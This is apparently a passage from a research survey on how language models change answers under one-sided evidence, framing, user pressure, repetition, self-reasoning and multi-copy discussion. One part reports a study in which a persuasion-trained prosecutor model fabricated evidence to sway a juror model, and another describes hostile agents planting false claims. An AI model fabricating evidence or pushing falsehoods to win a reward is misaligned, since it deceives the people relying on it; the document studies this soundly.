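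The standard theory also assumes that the sender commits to a rule for what to report. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that AI advisers fit a different theory, called cheap talk, because they usually see the information first and cannot bind themselves to a rule. In the basic model of cheap talk, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's guess to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.12, the receiver can't trust an exact figure. At most, it can trust a message that the number is above or below 0.26, and it should guess 0.63 if the message is "above". A receiver that believes exact figures from such a sender will guess too high.

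*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the classic examples into exchanges between language models. In one, a professor writes a recommendation letter and an employer decides whether to hire the student. An algorithm searches for better prompts for both sides, aiming for a point where neither can gain by changing its strategy. The results match those of the standard theory. However, the method builds in the sender's commitment to an announced policy, and ordinary users don't announce how they will choose what to paste into a chat.

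*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the receiving model how to be Bayesian in a court case, by ignoring the order and framing of the evidence and combining it all as if it had arrived at once. This could reduce order effects, but a model that followed these rules could still be misled by a prosecutor who selects which evidence to present. To correct for that, it would also need to account for how likely the prosecutor was to present that evidence if the defendant were innocent.

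*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest sign that a receiver discounts a persuader's messages too little. The experiment used trials from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played a juror. In one condition, the juror started at a 0.1 probability of conviction. Before training, three messages from the prosecutor raised this by an average of 0.49. After training that rewarded the prosecutor for changing the juror's belief, the average increase was 0.86, which brought the average final belief to 0.96.

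A juror who knew what this prosecutor was trained to do could not coherently start at 0.1 and expect to finish at 0.96, because that would violate the martingale property. Some of the rise may have occurred because the starting belief, which the researchers set without regard to the evidence, was too low for these cases. But the prosecutor also invented evidence, and its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Across 8,800 arguments, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, even after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the sending model. Some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger changes.

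A direct test of discounting would give a model the same evidence each time and vary only what it is told about how that evidence was selected. In the earlier example of the five heads, a model that gave the same answer whether it was told that the sender had shown every toss or had hidden the tails would not be discounting.

### The same facts in different words

*FramingQA* (2026) defines a framing effect as a change in the answer when a question's wording changes but the evidence and the fact it determines stay the same. The wording can favor one answer, presuppose something or shift the emphasis.

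In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, University of Waterloo researchers tested whether chatbots favor existing arrangements. Six chatbots judged the same trade-offs, with each plan described both as already in place and as new (ScholarPeer, *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo*, 2026). They agreed to proceed with 70% of plans described as already in place and 34% of those described as new (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026), so at least 36% of the answers must have depended on the description. Across 28,800 prompts, the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the current course than changing it (DeWeerdt, *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, 2026).

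ScholarPeer reports no clear preference for the status quo in advice on recipes and home heating. Where the preference does appear, it may be partly reasonable, because people may have made plans around an existing policy and ending it may cost money. A model could take these effects into account and still be consistent. But if a prompt already lists all the advantages and disadvantages, the word "existing" should make little difference.

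Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar pattern in models' votes on Swiss referendums. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. A habit of answering no would produce the same votes, but it couldn't explain why the Waterloo models answered yes to most existing plans.

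Political vocabulary can also change a model's answer. One side may call a tax on inheritances an "estate tax" and the other a "death tax". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms moved all seven open-weight models it tested toward the position the terms suggested. Swapping the terms reversed the model's position in 24.0% of pairs in multiple-choice questions, but in 9.8% when models answered in their own words. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much wording matters in an ordinary chat. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect than changing the terms.

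*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) directly compared the effects of framing and order, but only in one model, Google's Gemma 4. A source's framing had about four times as much influence as its position. Framing here included both the header and body of the source, so it covered much more than a label.

The words a user chooses to express a belief can affect whether a model keeps track of that belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models with 18 expressions of belief. If a user says "I vaguely remember that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and then asks whether they remember this, the right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. Models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true information than on false information with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points less accurate with "I seriously doubt". Models that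 explicitly checked the facts did worse on false information, apparently because they corrected the user instead of answering the question. Adding a single instruction could reverse the failure. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also evaluates how models respond to different expressions of belief.

Some differences in how a user states an opinion are evidence about whether it is correct. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the ways of stating an opinion into 21 types, which vary in expertise, confidence, social pressure and other features. A model has some reason to take a user's view of a heart drug more seriously if the user says they are a cardiologist, but not if they say disagreement will upset them. Confidence falls between these two cases, since confident people may be right more often, but not always by much.

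### When a shift after one-sided reading is an error

A model that reads a study published after its training has new evidence, and should adjust its answer even if the user chose the study to support one side. How much it should adjust depends on what information it has about how the study was chosen. A model that reads five passages that all agree, with no hint that anyone left out the other side, has some reason to change its answer. The changes that Naphade recorded with different documents are therefore not clearly mistakes. But a paraphrase of a passage the model has already read shouldn't change its answer further.

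The changes the models made after reading famous books are harder to justify. Their training data probably already included *The Prince* and *Capital*, or long discussions of them. Grok 4 changed 10 of its 51 choices after reading Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). The book contains no evidence about TikTok or the federal minimum wage, though Burke's general arguments about tradition could bear on some modern policies. The experiment had no control, so a few of those changes may also be random.

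The direction of the changes is more informative, because a reader could have guessed it from the titles. All seven conservative texts moved Grok 4's ratings away from its original positions, by between 10 and 56 points. A coherent reasoner might find one book more convincing than expected and another less so, but it couldn't expect every conservative book to make it more conservative. Seven texts are too few to settle whether Grok 4 updates coherently, and nobody asked it to predict its changes beforehand.

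Another possible explanation is that the model, having just summarized the spirit of the book, answered the policy questions partly from the book's point of view. Asking the questions again after it had listed the best objections to the book, and explicitly requesting its own view, would help show whether its position had changed or it was still summarizing the book.

Many of the 51 policies also depend on values, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much weight to give liberty or equality. Researchers could still test for consistency by giving a model one conservative and one progressive book in both orders, each time in a new conversation. If the final answer always followed the last book, a user could choose the model's political position by choosing the final document.

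## Experiments on disagreement and pressure without new evidence

A user can also try to change a model's answer without offering evidence, by objecting to it or repeating a false claim. To measure the effect, experimenters ask questions with known answers, pick out those the model gets right, and have a simulated user disagree. They then ask again and count how many answers changed.

An objection without new evidence can still be a reason for a model to lower its confidence, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8. A user who is right 70% of the time, independently of the model, prefers the other answer. The odds of the model's answer then fall by a factor of 0.7/0.3, from 4 to 1.7, which is a probability of 0.63. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. If it had started at 0.6, the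 same objection would have lowered the probability to 0.39, and the model should have switched.

A repeated objection adds no evidence, just as a paraphrase of a document the model has already read adds none. A model that treated three identical objections as independent evidence would lower its confidence from 0.8 to 0.24.

### Telling firmness from stubbornness

A low reversal rate doesn't show that a model handles objections well, since a model that never changed any answer would have a perfect score. Experimenters therefore also need to test cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user supplies the right one. A model that accepts 90% of both correct and mistaken objections is no better at telling them apart than a model that accepts 10% of both. With either model, a user who is unsure of their own objection learns nothing from whether the model accepts it.

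Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, ran both tests on nine models. They used multiple-choice exam questions from fields such as law and health, and safety questions with one safe answer. The simulated user argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model had first answered correctly, and for the right answer if it hadn't. After each of three persuasive messages, the researchers asked the original question again, then removed this check from the context. The table shows how often the models had changed their answers after the third message.

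| Model | Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Exam | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | Safety | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Exam | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Safety | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 71.7% | 94.2% |

Misleading persuasion cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the exam questions from 55.9% to 27.3%, and GPT-4o kept 48.9% of its correct answers. Tan and colleagues at one point describe the 27.3% as the share of correct answers that GPT-4o kept, but it is a share of all the questions. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost anything the user said about the exam questions. On the safety questions, it gave up safe answers more readily than unsafe ones, as did four of the other six open-weight models.

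Six of the seven kinds of persuasion included an argument or emotional appeal. The seventh only asserted an answer and repeated it, so it is the purest test of pressure. Under bare assertion, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together corrected an average of 78.1% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32.2% of their right ones. When the user added supporting evidence, written by another model, these figures rose to 85.8% and 40.9%. The evidence therefore increased abandonment of right answers slightly more than correction of wrong ones (8.7 versus 7.7 percentage points). On average, the open-weight models abandoned slightly more of their right answers under bare assertion (76.0%) than when the user added evidence (74.0%).

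A model that can't tell good corrections from bad ones may still do fairly well on the mirror test. Models are probably less confident, on average, in the answers they get wrong, so a model that accepted any correction when its confidence was low would accept more good corrections than bad ones. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model recognized the right answer when the user suggested it.

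*Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting both tests from the same position. Its questions come from a US medical licensing exam (MedQA), Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and clinical cases published as reader challenges in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). The model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers proposed another answer, either right or wrong, without arguing for it, and asked the model whether it would stick or switch. The table shows how often models switched to right and wrong proposals.

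| Model | MedQA, right / wrong | JAMA, right / wrong | MedMCQA, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% / 4% | 93% / 20% | 89% / 21% |
| GPT-4o | 92% / 15% | 94% / 53% | 91% / 37% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 85% / 29% | 88% / 47% | 72% / 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 92% / 39% | 93% / 60% | 86% / 39% |
| Average of all 17 models | 66% / 36% | 71% / 48% | 67% / 43% |

On MedQA, GPT-5.2 was about 22 times as likely to switch to a right proposal as to a wrong one, so a switch was about 13 decibans of evidence that the proposal was right. On the harder JAMA cases, a switch by GPT-4o was only about 2.5 decibans of evidence, a ratio of about 1.8, so a doctor who saw it switch to their diagnosis would have learned very little about whether the diagnosis was right.

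Guo and colleagues write that most of the models tend toward "blind switching", which they define as accepting right and wrong proposals at nearly equal rates. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, since 12 of the 17 models accepted right proposals on MedQA at least 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

### One objection or many

The same study tested whether models could keep an answer when offered a series of alternatives. In the main version, the model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers then proposed the remaining wrong answers one at a time, and a single switch counted as failure. They compared how often the model kept the right answer to the end with its accuracy when it saw all the options at once.

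GPT-5.2's scores fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.8% on MedQA and from 78.5% to 76.2% on the JAMA cases. GPT-4o's scores fell from 85.5% to 80.0% on MedQA and from 69.2% to 52.5% on the JAMA cases, and those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 73.6% to 56.3% and from 67.2% to 37.8%. The 17 models lost an average of 13.5 to 17.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for much of that average. The largest fell from 70.2% to 5.9% on MedQA. All three scored about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two datasets. A model that made every choice by coin toss would keep the right answer 6.25% of the time on questions with five options and 12.5% on questions with four. The Qwen3 models also accepted both right and wrong proposals about half the time. This looks more like random answering than persuasion, and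 the question format may have caused it. Without these three models, the average loss falls to between 7 and 10 points.

Some of the remaining loss may come from the scoring. A model that makes each of four choices correctly 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time, even if the user's suggestions have no special influence. Guo and colleagues see the loss as a real drawback of conversation, since a patient who raises one worry after another gives the model several chances to go wrong.

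Models were worse at maintaining that none of the proposals was right. When every proposal was wrong, GPT-5.2 kept answering "none of the above" to the end on 69.5% of MedQA questions and 49.0% of JAMA cases, while GPT-4o did so on 41.0% and 19.2%. Guo and colleagues also report how far these rates fell from a baseline, but the baseline figures in their table are identical to the accuracy figures from the other test, so the size of the fall is unclear.

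Repeating one falsehood had a much smaller effect on most models in an experiment by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), they gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", 50 times each, keeping the whole conversation in the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 of them on the fiftieth repetition.

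Some models went back and forth between rejecting and accepting the same statement. In *Study*, the university's own account, Kelley quotes senior researcher Marvin Slepian's warning that a user's decision might then depend on when they asked. A model with a steady 40% chance of affirming a statement will also go back and forth, because its tokens are selected at random, so the oscillation doesn't necessarily mean that the model's underlying probabilities changed.

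Most of the errors did not persist outside the original conversation. When Rodriguez and colleagues presented the false answers again in a new conversation, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them, although some of these models had made few errors. If the user instead retracts the false claim in the same conversation, the model may be less likely to correct itself, because the earlier messages remain in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) proposes testing this by having a user repeatedly argue for a false answer and then withdraw it.

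Deleting repetitions of a false claim can help a model reject it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was traveling all week. In 220 cases where a model had accepted the claim, the researchers asked it again whether the participant was traveling. With the full conversation in the context, 58% of the answers were false. Removing the most influential message reduced this only to 50%, but removing all the messages that supported the claim reduced it to 2%. Removing the same number of messages at random reduced it to 41%. The remaining copies of a claim can therefore sustain a false answer after the most influential copy is removed.

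In another experiment, researchers repeatedly challenged the correct answers of 15 models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in every model, and about 80% of the concessions came after the first objection, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The experiment is part of *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) states that the models in the report answered about 90% of climate questions accurately in English.

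If both figures describe the same conversations, accuracy fell roughly 26 points after the first objection and only about 7 more after all the later ones combined. With a starting accuracy of 90%, a second objection that overturned the same share of the remaining correct answers would have lowered accuracy by about another 18 points. The models apparently abandoned some correct answers at the first objection and kept others through several. Every model eventually adopted some false views, but, as Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that every model changed every answer.

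In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to persuade another to accept a debatable opinion or a false answer to a factual question, using arguments as well as pressure. The study compared one persuasive message with several, and the second model rated its agreement from 1 to 5 throughout the conversation. The persuaders were most effective in their first two turns. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were more flexible on matters of opinion.

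Comparing turns this way favors the early ones, because Bozdag and colleagues ended a conversation once the model agreed completely. A model that is easy to persuade on a claim will usually give in early, so later messages faced more resistant cases. The early losses are still real for a user who objects only once.

### Asking for confidence

People who repeatedly express an attitude can become harder to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether asking a model how sure it is also makes it harder to persuade. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Six other models then received up to four rounds of messages that GPT-4o wrote in support of the wrong answer. Some messages only repeated a claim and others argued for it. In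 half of the tests, the model also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5.

Asking for the score made models less resistant, on average, in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points across all conditions, but it barely changed on general knowledge and medical questions when the researchers used only the basic persuasive messages. Much of the average drop came from tests that added something else, such as an instruction assigning the model a level of confirmation bias. With that instruction alone, GPT-4o-mini's resistance on general knowledge was 85.3%, and adding the request for a score lowered it to 36.1%.

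Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B mostly became more resistant when they gave a score. With the basic messages, Mistral's resistance on general knowledge rose by 36.3 points. The effect of asking for a score evidently depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. Huang, Kwak and An offer several possible explanations without choosing between them, including that producing a score interferes with keeping the answer stable.

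In conversations that ended in a reversal, confidence scores started at an average of 4.2 and fell in each round before the answer changed. A developer could treat a falling score as a warning, but would have to check that asking for the score doesn't make reversals more likely.

### Training models to resist and to accept

In the same study, a simple instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60.1% to 95.0%. Training on 400 examples of failures raised it to 98.6%. For Llama 3.3-70B, the instruction raised resistance from 13.1% to 39.2%, but the training made almost no difference. Huang, Kwak and An also checked that the trained models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion. Neither measure shows whether these models would still accept a good correction.

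Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two replies to the same conversation more probable relative to the worse one. They built the pairs of replies from the model's own conversations in the persuasion test. GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply to each persuasive message, refuting it if it was misleading and agreeing if it was a valid correction.

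Each message produced two pairs, so a conversation with three messages supplied six. One pair favored the ideal reply over the model's original reply, and the other favored the correct answer when the researchers asked the question again. One version of the model learned only from refutations, and another learned from both refutations and agreements. Both also learned from examples that rewarded a correct initial answer.

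The last column of the table, calculated from Tan and colleagues' results, gives the model's final accuracy if the user is equally likely to be helpful or misleading on each question. The helpful user corrects only wrong answers, and the misleading user challenges only right ones.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Final accuracy with mixed users |
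|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exam | 98.7% | 96.7% | 50.2% |
| Instructed to be cautious | Exam | 98.6% | 94.8% | 50.5% |
| Trained to resist | Exam | 14.4% | 6.6% | 39.8% |
| Trained to resist and accept | Exam | 89.4% | 73.5% | 51.7% |
| Original | Safety | 71.7% | 94.2% | 48.1% |
| Instructed to be cautious | Safety | 87.3% | 81.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained to resist | Safety | 1.2% | 0.7% | 89.8% |
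| Trained to resist and accept | Safety | 70.3% | 14.0% | 86.6% |

On the safety questions, training the model both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept valid corrections raised its accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%, and it still accepted most valid corrections. The model trained only to resist accepted almost none. But it did slightly better than the model trained on both when users offered a mix of misleading persuasion and valid corrections, because training had raised its initial accuracy from 72% to 90% and left few errors to correct.

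On exam questions, training on both kinds of reply raised accuracy under misleading persuasion only from 1.3% to 9.9%, and accuracy with mixed users by just 1.5 points. One likely reason is that a model can often recognize the safe answer from its content, but must know the subject to judge a correction to an exam question. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered only 37% of the exam questions correctly. The persuasive messages used in training and testing also came from the same process, so the results may not carry over to real users.

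### Why the reversal rates differ so widely

The same model can give up correct answers at very different rates from one set of questions to another. Under misleading persuasion, GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its correct exam answers but 12.5% of its correct safety answers. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment, no model affirmed a repeated falsehood in more than 12.3% of turns.

Question difficulty explains part of the variation. Most models are certain how many sides a square has, but GPT-4o got only 55.9% of the exam questions right before anyone challenged it. All seven models in the Arizona experiment were more vulnerable on obscure topics. In Huang, Kwak and An's tests, average resistance to the basic messages was 43.5% on general knowledge and 18.0% on medical questions.

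Difficulty matters largely because it affects the model's initial confidence, and even an ideal reasoner would switch more readily from an answer it gave a probability of 0.6 than from one it gave 0.8. In the same tests, models tended to change their less confident answers sooner. The questions were chosen because GPT-4o found them easy, but a model with 3 billion parameters may not have been as confident about them.

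The kind of pressure also matters, but a tactic that works on one model may backfire on another. A note giving the persuader a supervisor's role raised Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge from 8.9% to 27.4% but lowered Llama 3.3-70B's from 45.3% to 31.6%. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), which studied challenges in four-turn conversations, also found that each model was unreliable in its own way.

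The same answers can produce different results under different scoring rules. If a model affirms a falsehood once in each 50-turn conversation, it fails in 2% of turns but 100% of conversations. Huang, Kwak and An's measure of resistance is 100% minus the share of all questions on which a model went from right to wrong. A model that starts with 60% of its answers right and changes all of those to wrong ones scores 40%, the same as a model that starts with every answer right and changes 60% to wrong ones. On Bozdag and colleagues' scale, a move from "oppose" to "neutral" counts as a third of the maximum possible increase, but a count of reversals might not include it.

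Some reversals would have happened without pressure. In the meeting-scheduling task, all 220 cases began with a model accepting the false claim, but only 58% of the answers were false when the researchers asked again with the full conversation in place. Estimating how often this happens requires a neutral control, as in the tests of one-sided reading.

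## Conversations left to run: a model alone, two models, a model and a person

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to change them, for example when a model reasons at length by itself, two models discuss a question, or a user wants to talk it over. Many of these conversations settle on a stable answer or a recurring theme, often for reasons that have little to do with the truth.

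### A model reasoning alone

The Martingale Score is meant to detect belief entrenchment without needing to know the right answers. It measures how well a model's current belief predicts its next change, which a coherent reasoner's belief would not do. He and colleagues had models reason about many questions, with GPT-4o as the judge of the belief expressed at each step, and fitted a straight line to the results:

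change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. If the slope is 0.1, a belief of 0.9 rises on average 0.08 more than a belief of 0.1 does, or falls 0.08 less.

The questions were of three kinds. Some came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. For the rest, the model decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract and the reviews. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

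When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If the slope stayed at 0.037, two beliefs that started 0.40 apart would be 0.48 apart after five steps. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope across the whole study, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

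Combinations with larger Martingale Scores also tended to make less accurate forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always forecasting 0.5, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. But this comparison used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it links inaccuracy to predictable changes in either direction, whether beliefs become more extreme or drift back toward the middle, rather than to entrenchment specifically. He and colleagues also concede that they did not establish the link for paper reviews.

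### What a positive slope can mean

The underconfident reasoner mentioned earlier, which says 0.6 about claims that are true 80% of the time, would have a positive slope even if it updated perfectly. Suppose it also says 0.4 about claims that are true 20% of the time, and receives a hint that is right 60% of the time. A favorable hint raises 0.6 to 0.69, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 0.50. The reasoner expects favorable hints 52% of the time, which would leave its average belief at 0.6. But they arrive 56% of the time, because more of the claims are true than it thinks, so the average rises to about 0.608. Beliefs that start at 0.4 fall to about 0.392. The resulting slope is 0.077, well within the range of the averages that He and colleagues report.

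Overconfidence has the opposite effect, so an overconfident model that also entrenches its beliefs could score close to zero.

Accuracy could help separate these explanations, because an underconfident reasoner that uses its hints well should forecast better after receiving them. He and colleagues compared forecasts across combinations of model, prompt and method, but comparing each model's forecasts before and after it reasoned would test this more directly.

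Errors in measuring the first belief push the slope down. If the judge scores a belief too high at first and correctly afterward, the belief seems to fall. Suppose a set of beliefs doesn't change and has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the judge's first readings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured slope would be −0.0025/(0.04 + 0.0025), or about −0.06. The judge probably makes such errors, since its scores had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters. The real slopes may be higher than the reported ones.

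The slope can also be positive when high beliefs fall. If reasoning made a model more skeptical of everything, so that beliefs of 0.9 fell by 0.01 and beliefs of 0.1 fell by 0.09, the slope would be 0.1. The score shows that earlier beliefs predict later changes, but finding the cause also requires knowing the model's calibration and the direction of the changes.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

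A simpler test, used by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *From Drift to Coherence*, gives the model only its own answers to react to. It builds on work by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), who found violations of the martingale property on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was true of ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly from the model.

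In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question many times in a single reply, one letter per line. The model sampled each letter from its current probabilities, and that letter then became part of the context for the next one. The probabilities may drift within a single run, since an unlikely early answer can make the same answer more likely later. But if the model is coherent, the probabilities averaged over many runs should be the same for the first answer as for the fiftieth.

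On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. They suggest that a few earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which it then keeps reproducing.

The stable answers were much less accurate than the model's ordinary ones. The table compares the results of asking once with those of a long run of repeated answers. In some runs, the prompt also included one or five answers the same model had given when asked separately.

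| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC (science) | TinyMMLU (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated, with one separate answer | 74.0% | 77.8% | 59.2% |
| Repeated, with five separate answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

The model was capable of more accurate answers than its repeated ones, because five of its own answers, which contain no outside information, restored its accuracy. The request for a list may have been part of the problem. The prompt illustrated the format with a mixed sequence of letters. Kim and colleagues found that models copied only the format, but a model may still vary its answers more in a list than in separate replies.

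The five separate answers also removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced the drift, too, by training the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would reach a few answers later. On all three sets of questions, the trained model with five separate answers had better Brier scores than the original model asked once. But the researchers warn that the method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. Similarly, if a user keeps asking the same question in one chat until the answer stops changing, the stable answer may only reflect the earlier replies.

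### Discussion between copies of a model

Several copies of a model can discuss a question before giving a joint answer. Developers hope the copies will catch each other's mistakes, but part of any improvement could come from having more than one answer to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects. Five copies of a model answered each question independently. In the voting condition, the most common answer immediately became the joint answer. In the discussion conditions, each copy read the others' answers and revised its own for several rounds before the vote.

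The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions, in areas such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five copies, two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, five rounds of discussion, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion was less accurate than voting alone, and accuracy fell further with more discussion. For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of discussion comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and discussion 76%. On the other six sets, the two were about equal (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for discussion). Llama was 2.5 percentage points more accurate with voting even when arithmetic was excluded. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped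 slightly on medical questions, where accuracy was 84.2% with two rounds of discussion and 82.4% with voting.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which each copy's belief is like an urn of marbles, each marked with a possible answer. A copy draws a marble at random, states the answer on it and puts it back. It then adds one marble for every answer it heard, including its own. Suppose five copies each start with three marbles for the right answer and two for a wrong one. On average, three of the five stated answers will be right, so the expected share of right marbles after the round is 6/10, the same as before. But four copies may draw the right answer, which raises the share to 7/10 and makes right answers more likely in later rounds. If only two draw it, the share falls to 5/10 and right answers become less likely. The share eventually settles in every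 discussion, sometimes well above where it started and sometimes well below.

The urn model tracks belief in the right answer, which should rise as evidence comes in, as it did in the earlier example of the biased coin. A constant average is therefore not a sign of good reasoning here. If discussion leaves the average unchanged, the copies have learned nothing about the question from each other.

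Voting can improve accuracy even when no individual copy becomes more accurate. If five copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the majority is right 68% of the time. Copies that have read each other's answers are less independent, which probably explains part of the loss after discussion.

In the urn model, copies count answers without judging the arguments for them, so the model leaves out the main reason to expect discussion to help. A copy that could recognize a correct proof would move toward the right answer more often than away from it. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, so these two small models mostly behaved as the urn model predicts. Arithmetic may be an exception. After five rounds, the Qwen copies' vote was right on 67% of the problems,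 while a single copy working alone was right on 81%. Some discussions seem to have turned a correct majority into an incorrect one.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the discussions toward correct answers. When they prevented copies from changing a correct answer, average accuracy rose to about 82% or more, but this requires knowing the correct answer in advance. A practical version, in which copies kept their answer if it matched the previous majority, reached about 76% for Qwen after two rounds, slightly below the 76.9% for voting with no discussion.

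The subject of a discussion can affect whether it entrenches beliefs. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides in the Martingale Score study, none of the 18 slopes for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but all 18 slopes for paper reviews were positive.

### Recurring end states

Conversations between two models with no question to answer often end in the same place. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that describes the model's safety tests, includes a study of conversations between two copies of the model. Nautilus reports that the copies received only open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom." One of the researchers recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that almost every conversation turned quickly to consciousness and philosophy, moved on to "spirals of gratitude" and ended in what Anthropic calls a spiritual bliss state. Ko and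 Geiping (2026) report in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that over 90% of the conversations followed this path, and they describe the last stage as dissolving into symbols with a very small vocabulary.

One proposed explanation is that small tendencies build up. If each copy responds to warmth with slightly more warmth, thirty exchanges can turn a polite greeting into ecstatic language. The copies would then converge without any new information, since each has only the other's text to react to.

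Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether other models do the same. They paired copies of seven models for 60-message conversations that opened with "Hello!" and had no task. Four of the models (Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) reached the spiritual or symbolic stage within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the stages of the conversations, including its own.

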